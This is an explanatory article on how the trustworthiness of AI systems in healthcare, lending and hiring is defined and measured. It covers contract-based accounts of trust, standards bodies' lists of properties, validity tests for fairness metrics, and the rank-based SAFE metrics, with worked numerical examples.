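# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems: auditable metrics across healthcare, finance and hiring

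## What trustworthiness means and what measuring it requires

The trustworthiness of an AI system consists of the properties of the system, and of the people who build and run it, that justify trusting it. Hospitals use AI systems to help decide which patients a doctor sees first, banks to help decide who gets a loan, and employers to help decide which applicants get an interview. The people affected can rarely inspect the software, so they and the regulators who act for them depend on other people's claims about it, such as that it is accurate or that it treats men and women alike. Researchers and standards bodies have tried to turn such claims into numbers that an outsider can check. Their success depends first on what the terms mean, and so does whether a number means the same thing in a hospital as in a bank or a personnel office.

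### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A hospital's emergency department might use a triage model that scores every arriving patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that nurses can attend first to the patients with high scores. The hospital relies on the model in the sense that it plans its work assuming the scores are roughly right. Philosophers usually hold that trust requires more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives their usual test, which is how people may fittingly react to a failure. Someone can fittingly feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks.

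Trust here means the attitude of a person or institution that accepts being vulnerable to what a system or its makers do. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or its makers, and either can exist without the other. Whether it makes sense to trust a machine at all is a separate dispute. According to the same entry, past some threshold, the more closely we monitor people, the less we trust them. On this view, an audit partly replaces trust, and a hospital that has a doctor recheck every score hardly trusts its model at all.

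Nurses infer how trustworthy an AI model is from cues such as a coloured bar on a screen or the memory of last week's false alarm. The view they form is the model's perceived trustworthiness, which may differ from its actual trustworthiness. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) summarises an account by Schlicker and colleagues in which this view is accurate only if relevant cues are available and people notice and use them. Cues with little bearing on quality, such as interface design, can mislead people. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both the actual and the perceived kind. This ambiguity matters for measurement because a questionnaire that asks nurses how much confidence they have in the model measures perceived trustworthiness. *From Trust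 to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cautions that, with all measures of this type, users may misjudge actual trustworthiness.

Different parties may also need to trust the same system. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts a collection of texts on the subject by who trusts, in what, and on what basis. It distinguishes users (the nurses), subjects (the patients), whom the system's output affects whether or not they chose it, and controllers, who build, buy, assess or regulate the system. Any of them may trust the technology, the organisation behind it, or the laws and sanctions around both. Most metrics reflect the formal criteria that controllers apply. Knowles and colleagues warn that these criteria may not match what users and subjects care about; lay ideas of fairness, for instance, do not always agree with statistical ones.

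### Trust that a contract will hold

"The hospital trusts the model" is an incomplete sentence, since it leaves open what the hospital trusts the model to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build their account on this point. They call the missing part a contract, meaning an explicit or implicit commitment about how the system will behave. Let H be a person, M a model and C a contract. Then:

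- M is trustworthy to C if M is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness to C causes it, and otherwise unwarranted.

The second condition means that trust requires risk. A nurse who already knows that a patient has sepsis, and would act the same whatever the model's score, is not trusting the model. For the same reason, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a system on a trivial task does not measure trust. Trustworthiness does not require risk, so an expert can test the model without being exposed to its mistakes, which makes outside assessment possible.

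The third condition is that the model's trustworthiness must cause the user's trust. Suppose a nurse trusts a triage model because it has a polished interface. The nurse will often be right, because large budgets tend to pay for both good interfaces and good models. The trust is still unwarranted on this account, because it would not change if somebody put a worse model behind the same screen. Jacovi and colleagues derive an experiment from this condition, in which researchers measure how far users trust the model, make the model worse or better, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. They concede that such methods are underdeveloped. They also hold that distrust can be warranted, and useful, when a model cannot keep a contract that matters.

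Even trust that a model is correct needs a contract. Two credit-scoring models might each be right half the time, no better than a coin toss. One errs at random, but the other is far more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others, and an explanation of how it works reveals which groups. A loan officer can justifiably trust the second model for the groups it scores more accurately. The officer needs to know about this difference between groups, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

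The contract should also specify the context in which the model is used. A medical model may do well on patients who resemble those in its training data and badly on patients with rare features, even though its makers would describe its task the same way for both groups. The claim "The triage model is trustworthy" is therefore too vague to measure. A test could disprove a claim that names a task, a population and a tolerated error rate, such as "Among adults who arrive at this emergency department, the model flags at least 80% of those who develop sepsis within a day, and at most 10% of the rest." The tolerated error rate is easy to forget because Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as a capability that a model has or lacks, whereas every real triage model misses some patients. Somebody has to decide what rate of misses is acceptable and write it into the contract.

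The account fits the users of an AI system better than the people it is used on. A patient brought in unconscious can't choose whether to be vulnerable to a triage model, as the hospital can. The account also sets aside trust in the developer, on the grounds that this is ordinary trust between people. Both limitations matter for lending and hiring, where the person most exposed is an applicant who had no say in the choice of software.

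### The dimensions that standards bodies list

Contracts could concern almost anything, so standards bodies have listed the properties that people usually want. Two of these lists come up repeatedly. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, has seven entries: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), also known as TS 5723, is a vocabulary for information technology in general from two international standards organisations. It gives fifteen characteristics as examples.

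| Dimension | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ISO/IEC definition; part of "valid and reliable" | Closeness of results to true or accepted values |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC definition, plus limiting harm in unexpected settings | Keeping up performance in a variety of circumstances |
| Safety | ISO/IEC definition | Not endangering life, health, property or environment under defined conditions |
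| Fairness | Concern for equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | Absent |
| Privacy | Norms and practices that safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity | Freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs |
| Transparency | How far people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Clear, accessible presentation (of information); openness and accountability (of systems) |
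| Accountability | Paired with transparency, which it presupposes | Being answerable for actions, decisions and performance |

Fairness is conspicuously missing from the ISO/IEC examples. An employer could assess a screening tool against all fifteen characteristics without comparing how it treats men and women. The examples also omit explainability, but they include controllability and usability, which have no heading of their own in the NIST list. The vocabulary's notes do state that the relevant characteristics vary with sector and context, and an assessor is free to add one. When NIST compared its list with another standard, ISO/IEC 5339 on AI applications, it found no counterpart there for "safe" or "privacy-enhanced".

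ISO/IEC and NIST also define trustworthiness differently. ISO/IEC defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", so a triage model that performs very well is not trustworthy if nobody can verify its performance. On the contract account, the same model is trustworthy but lacks proof. The ISO/IEC definition also oddly ties the standard to expectations, which can be low. NIST treats trustworthiness as a social concept and a matter of degree, "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It adds that the characteristics trade off against each other (privacy techniques can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, for example), that few settings call for all of them, and that people must use judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds.

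Neither list is final. BSI's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022), the British standards body's catalogue entry for TS 5723, lists the document as current but under review. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also under revision, and a White House plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. That instruction bears most closely on fairness, the characteristic on which the two lists already differ most plainly.

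### From a property to a number

Fairness and robustness are constructs, which assessors cannot observe directly and have to infer from other evidence. An operationalisation specifies what evidence to use and the procedure for using it. A metric is the number that a stated procedure yields from stated data. For the triage model, the construct might be the ability to recognise patients who are becoming dangerously ill. Assessors might operationalise it by comparing the model's flags with the sepsis diagnoses that doctors record within a day.

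Those diagnoses are a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one that matters because that one is unavailable. If doctors and the model both miss a case, the model's answer will count as correct. The metric's validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, therefore depends on how well doctors diagnose. Repeatability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A second analyst who runs the same code on the same records should get exactly the same figure, but the missed cases would still count as correct answers.

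According to Jacovi and colleagues, the validity of such a test depends on three assumptions: the data represent the situation they come from and are correctly labelled; the situation does not shift much over time; and a good score implies the ability to keep the contract, while a bad score implies the lack of it. The third is the hardest to defend for a construct like fairness, which has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once. NIST calls a system "valid and reliable" when it fulfils the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so. Validity in the measurement sense is instead a property of the metric, so a fully valid metric can show that a system is useless.

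### Counting right and wrong answers

Many of the metrics in medicine, lending and hiring come from one small table. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients pass through the emergency department, 100 of them develop sepsis, and the model flags everyone whose score exceeds some threshold.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 true positives | 90 false positives | 170 |
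| Model does not flag | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 810/900, or 0.90. The false positive rate, the share of non-cases that it flags, is 90/900, or 0.10. The base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome, is 100/1,000, or 0.10. The overall proportion of correct answers is 890/1,000, which is lower than the 900/1,000 that a model would score if it never flagged anybody.

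A nurse looking at a flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient will develop sepsis. That share, the positive predictive value, is 80/170, or about 0.47. It depends on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a hospital where only 1% of arrivals develop sepsis uses the same model, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model will produce 8 true positives and 99 false positives among 1,000 patients. The chance that a flag is right falls to about 0.07, and nurses may sensibly begin to ignore the flags.

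All of these figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the plot in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a case and a non-case, so an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the ranking is right in 81,000 of them. The AUC is useful for comparing models before a threshold has been chosen. But two models with the same AUC can miss different numbers of patients at the threshold the hospital uses, and the AUC does not account for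 the base rate, which made so much difference to the nurse.

### Measuring, checking and comparing

People who ask for "auditable metrics" across several industries want trustworthiness to be measurable, outsiders to be able to check the measurements, and results to be comparable between domains. NIST's *Measure*, the metrics section of the framework's companion playbook, contains separate advice on each.

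A vendor may carefully measure the sensitivity of its triage model on patient records that it is not allowed to share. The figure may well be right, but outsiders have to take the vendor's word for it. Checking it requires access, as well as documentation of the test sets and methods so that someone else can repeat the work. This usually takes the form of an audit, in which someone examines evidence against stated criteria and reports the result. In certification, a third party goes further and formally states that a system, organisation or person meets a standard. An audit can end in an unfavourable report, and many audits do not lead to a certificate.

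Some claims can be checked without measurement. Under the ISO/IEC notes, verifiability includes both measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. For example, an auditor can establish from a hospital's records that a named doctor has the authority to override the model, and the same finding would be just as easy to understand in a bank. Where a characteristic cannot be measured, NIST recommends that organisations document and justify this, which at least lets an outsider examine the gap.

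Comparison is the most demanding of the three, and figures that pass an outside check may still not be comparable. Suppose a hospital reports a sensitivity of 0.80 for sepsis, a bank reports 0.80 for loan default, and an auditor confirms both figures. The hospital usually learns what happened to the patients its model did not flag, but the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its figure covers only the people it accepted. Although the formula is the same, the two scores may not relate to the underlying ability in the same way. Statisticians call it measurement invariance when they do. A metric can also be comparable without being open to outside checks. The share of hours in which a system was running means much the same in an emergency department as in a loan office, even if both operators keep their logs private.

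## How a principle is turned into a metric

An employer that claims its software screens job applicants fairly must define "fairly" in terms of something an outsider can count. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) breaks this task into four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO). VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the interdisciplinary group. Its members worried that the principles in most AI ethics guidelines were too vague to check or enforce.

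### From a value to an observable

A value is a general concern, such as justice. Criteria define what would fulfil or violate it. People usually cannot see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they look for signs that it does, called indicators. Observables are the quantities or graded answers that show how far each indicator holds.

Nobody can deduce a lower level from the one above it. The group illustrates this with a lake. Everyone may agree that the water should be of good quality, but some want to drink it and others to fish in it. The phosphate level is an indicator for both purposes, and drinkers want it lower than fishers do. A chemist can measure phosphate precisely without settling which reading is good. The group concludes that each level requires a new value judgement that people have to argue for.

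The same happens in hiring. Here is one possible route from the claim "Job applicants are screened fairly" to a count.

| Level | Choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Screening should be fair to men and women | Age, ethnicity, disability, and people who are at a disadvantage on several grounds at once |
| Criterion | Men and women who apply have the same chance of an interview | Whether similar individuals get similar treatment; whether the advertisement put women off applying |
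| Indicator | The share of each sex that the employer invites | Differences in qualifications; the reasons for each rejection |
| Observable | Applications and invitations in the employer's records for one year, with sex as stated by the applicant | Applicants who did not state their sex; changes during the year |

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply, and the employer invites 180 of the men and 110 of the women. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.275. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.61, the kind of figure New York's hiring audits rely on.

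Whether 0.61 is evidence of unfairness depends on the criterion. Another employer might prefer to say that *qualified* men and women should have the same chance. Suppose a panel has gone through the same applications and judged who was qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified and invited | 160 | 80 |
| Unqualified and invited | 20 | 30 |

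The software picks out 80% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women. It also lets through 10% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. By the second criterion the treatment is exactly equal, and the ratio is 1.00. Both ratios are correct. If *s* is the share of qualified applicants whom the software selects, *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects, and *b* the share of applicants who are qualified, then:

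selection rate = s × b + f × (1 − b) = f + (s − f) × b

When *s* and *f* are the same for both sexes but *b* differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless *s* equals *f*, in which case the software cannot tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones and is useless. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's sample table for justice, the top grade for checking training data requires both demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equality of odds (equal *s* and equal *f*). No useful tool can meet both requirements when *b* differs between groups. The Impact Group offered its tables as work in progress.

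The disagreement between the two criteria is about what may justify unequal treatment. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, make this explicit with a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. Let *b* now stand for a benefit, *s* for characteristics that are morally arbitrary, such as sex, and *d* for factors that are morally decisive. A system satisfies the principle if, for every level of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s′*:

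F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

The formula requires that people who are alike in the decisive factors face the same distribution of benefits, whatever group they belong to. The hypothetical software passes if qualifications are decisive and fails if nothing is. Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle which factors belong in *d*, but an employer that has to fill in the formula can no longer hide which factors it chose.

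"Qualified" also needs its own chain of steps from concept to measure. If the panel counts ten years of unbroken employment as a qualification, many mothers will be classed as unqualified. The software will still look even-handed because the unfairness entered through the definition, before anyone measured the results.

### What a published scheme counts

VDE later turned the approach into a detailed specification, VDE SPEC 90012. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, set out its indicators, which assessors grade from A to G. One indicator is whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. A single metric earns an E, and several earn a D. For an A, the metrics must match the developer's definition of fairness throughout the system's life, the developer must have worked them out with the affected groups, and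 the documentation must be public. The grades don't depend on the metrics' values, so the employer with an impact ratio of 0.61 could earn an A on this indicator.

The specification does set numerical thresholds for other things. For example, a developer whose data centres get at least 80% of their energy from renewable sources earns a C for that indicator. The indicator counts towards fairness because the specification puts ecology and supply-chain working conditions under that value. A difference between two hiring tools' fairness grades may therefore partly reflect how their developers power their data centres.

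The AI Ethics Impact Group anticipated some of this. It favoured combining requirements on the system, which are easier to verify and compare, with requirements on the process of building and using it, which cope better with contested values. It warned that process requirements alone may invite "fig leaf behaviour" from vendors with well-staffed compliance departments. Process grades are still useful, since an auditor can hardly check a fairness figure that nobody has computed, but they measure how a system is built and used, which is not what most applicants would ask about.

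Assessors also have to decide what they are grading. Hauschke and Hildebrandt define an "AI application" as something that is tied to a given context of use and can include the software around the model. They adapt this definition from the AI assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021. Context matters in hiring because a model that only ranks applicants has no selection rate until recruiters decide how far down the list to read. The same model can therefore have different impact ratios at two employers.

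### Does the metric fit? The case of cost and need

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence and political ideology, and have developed ways to test whether a measure fits. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these tests into research on algorithms. One of its cases is a type of model that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex health problems. Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors analysed one such model in 2019.

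The programmes are meant for the patients who would benefit most. The designers assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care and used the cost of care as a proxy for need. The models therefore predict a patient's future costs from past costs.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One gets all the care she needs, which costs $10,000 a year. The other gets only $6,000 worth because he lives far from a clinic and cannot easily take time off work. A programme enrols everyone with predicted costs above $8,000. If its model predicts both patients' costs perfectly, the programme will enrol her but not him, and a test of the model's accuracy will show no error.

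*Face validity*, the weakest of the social scientists' tests, would not have caught this. It checks whether the measurements look plausible, and these do, since sick people generally cost more than healthy ones. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares the test to rejecting a null hypothesis, because it can rule out an implausible measure but can't show that a plausible one is valid.

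*Content validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the whole of the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts: stating which understanding of the construct is in use, choosing the right observable properties, and relating them to the construct in the right way. The cost models do well on the first part because their designers clearly defined benefit. They fail on the second because costs reflect access to care as well as health, which someone could have noticed before collecting any data.

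*Convergent validity* requires agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Those measures must be chosen carefully. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two criminal risk scores will tend to agree if both use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and that this agreement is falsely reassuring. Two health models based on cost would agree for the same reason. A count of each patient's chronic conditions would be a more useful comparison.

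*Discriminant validity* fails when a measure varies with something it should not capture. Obermeyer's team found that only 18% of the patients the model identified for enrolment were Black. Jacobs and Wallach write that one might have expected the opposite pattern, because Black Americans are in much worse health on average. However, the 18% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the patients were Black and how ill they were.

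The comparison under *predictive validity* is stronger evidence. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related things that did not go into it. Obermeyer's team looked at patients' health status, which the model did not use, and found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. The team traced the gap to unequal access to care, which meant that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs. Computer scientists usually check something different, which is whether a model predicts its own target well on new data. A cost model can pass that check in both groups.

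Jacobs and Wallach add *hypothesis validity*, which is how well measurements support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. It overlaps with predictive validity, and some traditions merge the two.

Their last test, *consequential validity*, considers the effects of using the measurements. The cost models widened existing racial disparities in health by steering extra help away from Black patients who needed it. *Position* (2025), which applies the same tests to generative AI, notes that this test has a very different focus from the others. A measure could be perfectly accurate and still do harm in use, and it is debatable whether that makes it invalid or merely unwise to use. The answer makes little practical difference to a hospital, since Jacobs and Wallach advise against using the measurements in such a case.

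Repeatability checks would not have exposed this error, because it was consistent, but they do catch some bad metrics. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Researchers now treat the case as an example of a wider problem called label bias, in which the relationship between the recorded outcome a model learns to predict and the thing people care about differs between groups. Standard evaluations can miss label bias, just as a test against doctors' diagnoses misses the sepsis cases that doctors overlook. A hiring model has the same weakness if it learns from the ratings of past managers who underrated women. The tests themselves have also been applied elsewhere, as in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which uses them to question the now common practice of having language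 models judge the output of other AI systems.

### What researchers measure in practice

In a review of two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra and colleagues found that these tests were not routine, which is a reason not to take most published metrics at face value. They screened 235 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that discussed the concept in substance. Of these, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate their approach. Five of the other nine relied on surveys.

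The 43 papers also covered some properties much more often than others. Transparency came up in 21 of them, accountability in 12, robustness in 4 and, surprisingly for papers on trustworthiness, safety in only 3.

These figures cover a small part of the field. Engineers who test robustness mostly publish elsewhere, and the search would have missed a paper that validates a fairness metric without using the word "trustworthiness". So the review does not show that four-fifths of all AI metrics lack validation. The papers were also hard to classify. When three of the reviewers independently coded a quarter of them, their agreement was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.91 only after long discussion.

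The review also found that many researchers confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Several of the studies recorded how often people's answers agreed with the AI system's. In hiring, this would mean counting how often recruiters accept the software's recommendations. Recruiters might accept 90% of them because the software is excellent, or because they are too tired or rushed to check. Technical metrics such as precision avoid this problem, but nobody has established how much trustworthiness a given precision score represents.

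In a broader survey, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) sorted evaluation criteria from 63 publications under the seven principles in the EU's ethics guidelines. The survey shows where numerical metrics are lacking.

| EU principle | Metrics found |
|---|---|
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Many |
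| Technical robustness and safety | Several |
| Privacy and data governance | A handful |
| Transparency | A handful |
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Accountability | None |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |

Some rows are empty partly because McCormack and Bendechache usually take a metric to be a quantity that someone can calculate from interactions with the AI system. Querying a hiring tool won't show whether the employer answers complaints, but the employer's correspondence might. The share of complaints answered within 30 days would be a usable metric, although it wouldn't measure the quality of the replies. For environmental impact, the survey suggests counting the mathematical operations that a system requires. These principles may therefore be easier to measure than the table implies.

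Even the fuller rows should be read with care. McCormack and Bendechache report that researchers commonly assess the transparency of a system's outcomes by asking users how much they trust it, and they accept this as one criterion among others. Mehrotra and colleagues complain of exactly this confusion. A persuasive but false explanation would score well on such a measure.

### Standard criteria, and who gets to set them

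McCormack and Bendechache want standard metrics. In the work they surveyed, researchers typically devised metrics to show that their own techniques worked, and many neither explained their choice nor considered alternatives. An employer with the same freedom could calculate both ratios in the hiring example and publish only the 1.00. The EU's AI Act requires makers of certain high-risk systems to document why their performance metrics are appropriate, but there is little research to help them choose. Agreed metrics and thresholds would let regulators compare systems and make it harder for vendors to report only the metrics that favor them.

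The two argue that a medical device and a lending algorithm need different metrics, thresholds and trade-offs, and that regulators in each sector should help set them. In their example, researchers studying mortgage lending found none of the existing fairness metrics suitable and built a new one from parts of them.

The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a label like the energy-efficiency label on refrigerators, with ratings that do not depend on where the system is used. Regulators would classify each use by how much harm it could do and how dependent people are on the decision, and require higher ratings for riskier uses. Such a label is attractive to buyers, but it works better for documentation, such as a record of where the data came from, than for figures such as selection rates.

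Critics of standardisation have a more basic worry that whoever chooses the criteria decides whose concerns count. Truong and colleagues observe that communities affected by AI hold conflicting notions of fairness, and that researchers and evaluators often choose ad hoc which to measure. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed hardly ever examined who sets the criteria or whose harms count as significant.

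Jacobs and Wallach show how mathematics can hide a choice about what fairness means. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, a tool like this cannot equalise both the error rates and the meaning of a score. The two sides disagreed about what fairness is, though they appeared to be arguing about statistics, and defendants had little say in the question.

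The preface to VDE SPEC 90012 states that the procedure does not require all potential stakeholders to take part. It lists 17 experts in the project group, nine of whom worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP. Most of the others came from universities and research or consulting bodies, and no trade union, patients' association or consumer organisation appears on the list. Yet under the specification, developers get the best grade for fairness metrics only if they worked out those metrics with the people affected.

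This is a good argument for changing who sits on the committee, but a weaker one against having standards, because without a standard somebody still chooses the criteria, usually the vendor. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that anyone who measures a contested construct state which understanding of it they are using, not that everyone agree on one. The employer in the hiring example would then have to publish the selection rates and its reasons for treating ten years of unbroken employment as a qualification, and a rejected applicant could dispute those reasons without knowing any statistics.

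## Putting several properties on one scale and into one score

A bank that tests its loan model for accuracy, robustness and fairness might get an AUC, a percentage of changed decisions and an impact ratio, which can't be compared directly. Its board or regulator may only want to know whether the model is good enough. To answer with one number, someone has to put the metrics on a common scale and combine them into a composite score by a stated rule.

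SAFE is the most developed attempt to put several properties on one scale and combine them into one score. It is a family of metrics that Paolo Giudici, a statistician at the University of Pavia, has developed with various co-authors. The last three letters stand for accuracy, fairness and explainability. The S has stood for both security and sustainability, but its metric measures robustness. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the framework essentially equates security with robustness, so the theft of applicants' bank details would not change the score.

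*Statistical Methods for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports applications of the metrics in finance, health care and human resource management. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists SAFE as a way to get a single summary score, but the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

### Accuracy as a matter of order

Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA) measures how well a model puts cases in order. Raffinetti and Giudici designed it to extend the AUC beyond yes-or-no outcomes to others, such as credit grades or sums of money.

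Suppose a bank has lent to five people, two of whom defaulted. Its model ranks them from lowest to highest risk, and in that order their outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means default. The model made one mistake, rating the fourth person as riskier than the third. The table shows the cumulative number of defaults in the model's order, the worst possible order and the perfect order.

| Order | After 1 person | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
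|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (defaulters first) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model's | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Perfect (defaulters last) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

RGA is the distance from the worst order to the model's order, as a share of the distance from the worst order to the perfect one. The differences between the first two rows add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 5. Those between the first and last rows add up to 6, so RGA is 5/6, or about 0.83. In symbols, the definition that Giudici, in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, gives for *n* people amounts to:

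RGA = Σ (Dᵢ − Cᵢ) / Σ (Dᵢ − Lᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here Lᵢ, Dᵢ and Cᵢ are the shares of the total outcome that the first *i* people account for under three orderings. Lᵢ, the Lorenz curve, orders people by actual outcome from lowest to highest. Dᵢ, the dual Lorenz curve, uses the reverse order. Cᵢ, the concordance curve, orders people by the model's predictions from lowest to highest. Economists use the Lorenz curve to describe how unequally a country's income is spread.

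As with the AUC, a perfect order scores 1, a completely reversed order scores 0, and random predictions score 0.5 on average. When the outcome is binary, RGA equals the AUC, because the top of the fraction counts the correctly ordered pairs with different outcomes and the bottom counts all such pairs. The five borrowers form 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, and the model puts 5 of them in the right order. When the outcomes are sums of money, putting a pair in the wrong order lowers the score more the further apart the two sums are.

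This equality is reassuring for people who already use the AUC, but it doesn't show that RGA is the right way to extend the AUC. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes two other rank-based measures, the C index and the coefficient of predictive ability, that also reduce to the AUC for binary outcomes.

All such measures depend only on the order of the predictions. A model that predicts default risks of 2%, 4% and 6% gets the same score as one that predicts 20%, 40% and 60% for the same people. The difference matters a great deal to a bank that sets interest rates from the predictions, but hardly at all to one that lends to the safest half of its applicants.

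### Robustness and explainability as changes in order

Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025), in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, give a general formula that compares any two sets of values *Y* and *Z* for the same people. Up to details of how one draws the curves, it is:

RGX(Y, Z) = 1 − Σ |Cᵢ − Lᵢ| / Σ |Dᵢ − Lᵢ|

Now *C* accumulates the values of *Y* in the order set by *Z*. If *Y* is the actual outcomes and *Z* the predictions, the result is RGA. In the lending example, the model's row differs from the perfect row by 1 in a single place, which gives 1 − 1/6, or 5/6 again.

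For Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR), *Y* is the model's predictions on the original data and *Z* is its predictions on disturbed data. One disturbance is a "tail swap", which exchanges the highest 5% of values with the lowest 5% for every variable, such as the incomes of the richest and poorest applicants. RGR is 1 if both sets of predictions rank the applicants in the same order.

For Rank Graduation Explainability (RGE), *Z* is the predictions the model makes without one or more of its variables. The formula gives 1 if leaving them out changes nothing. When Giudici and his co-authors report on single variables, they reverse the scale, so a larger number means a more influential variable.

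These numbers are easy to misread. Giudici reproduces a report that AI agents wrote about a lending model, with explainability scores of 0.1673 for gender, 0.1106 for the purpose of the loan and 0.0001 for race. The agents interpreted the score for race as a lack of understanding of that variable's influence, but it meant that race had almost no direct influence on the order of the model's predictions. A lender should have been more worried about why gender scored highest. RGE also doesn't measure whether a loan officer or a rejected applicant can follow the model's reasoning, which is what most people would mean by explainability.

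A single RGR value depends on how badly the tester disturbed the data. To avoid picking one level, the SAFE papers calculate the metric at every severity *p* from 0 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve:

AURGR = ∫₀¹ RGR(p) dp

AURGE, the area for explainability, works in the same way, with *p* as the fraction of variables removed. For accuracy, the analyst sorts people by predicted score, divides them into segments and subtracts each segment's contribution from RGA in turn. AURGA is the area under the curve of the values that remain. Since this curve starts at RGA and falls with each subtraction, AURGA is well below the model's AUC, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the model.

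### Fairness as the spread of errors

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, define Rank Graduation Fairness (RGF) by asking whether a model's errors fall on different groups in the same pattern. Many fairness metrics compare final decisions, and so depend on where the lender sets its cut-off. RGF uses the predicted probabilities instead. For two groups, the calculation goes as follows:

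1. Find the error for each applicant. If the model gave a 30% probability of rejection and the lender rejected the applicant, the error is 0.7.
2. Line up all applicants from the smallest error to the largest.
3. For each group, trace how much of everyone's total error its members have contributed by each point in the line. A group that contributes 20% of the error has a curve that ends at 0.2.
4. Add the missing share (here 0.8) in equal steps along the line, so that every curve ends at 1. Call the completed curves *A* and *B*.

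The score is then:

RGF = 1 − Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / Σ |Dᵢ − Lᵢ|

where *D* and *L* are now the dual Lorenz and Lorenz curves of the errors. A score of 1 means that the two curves coincide.

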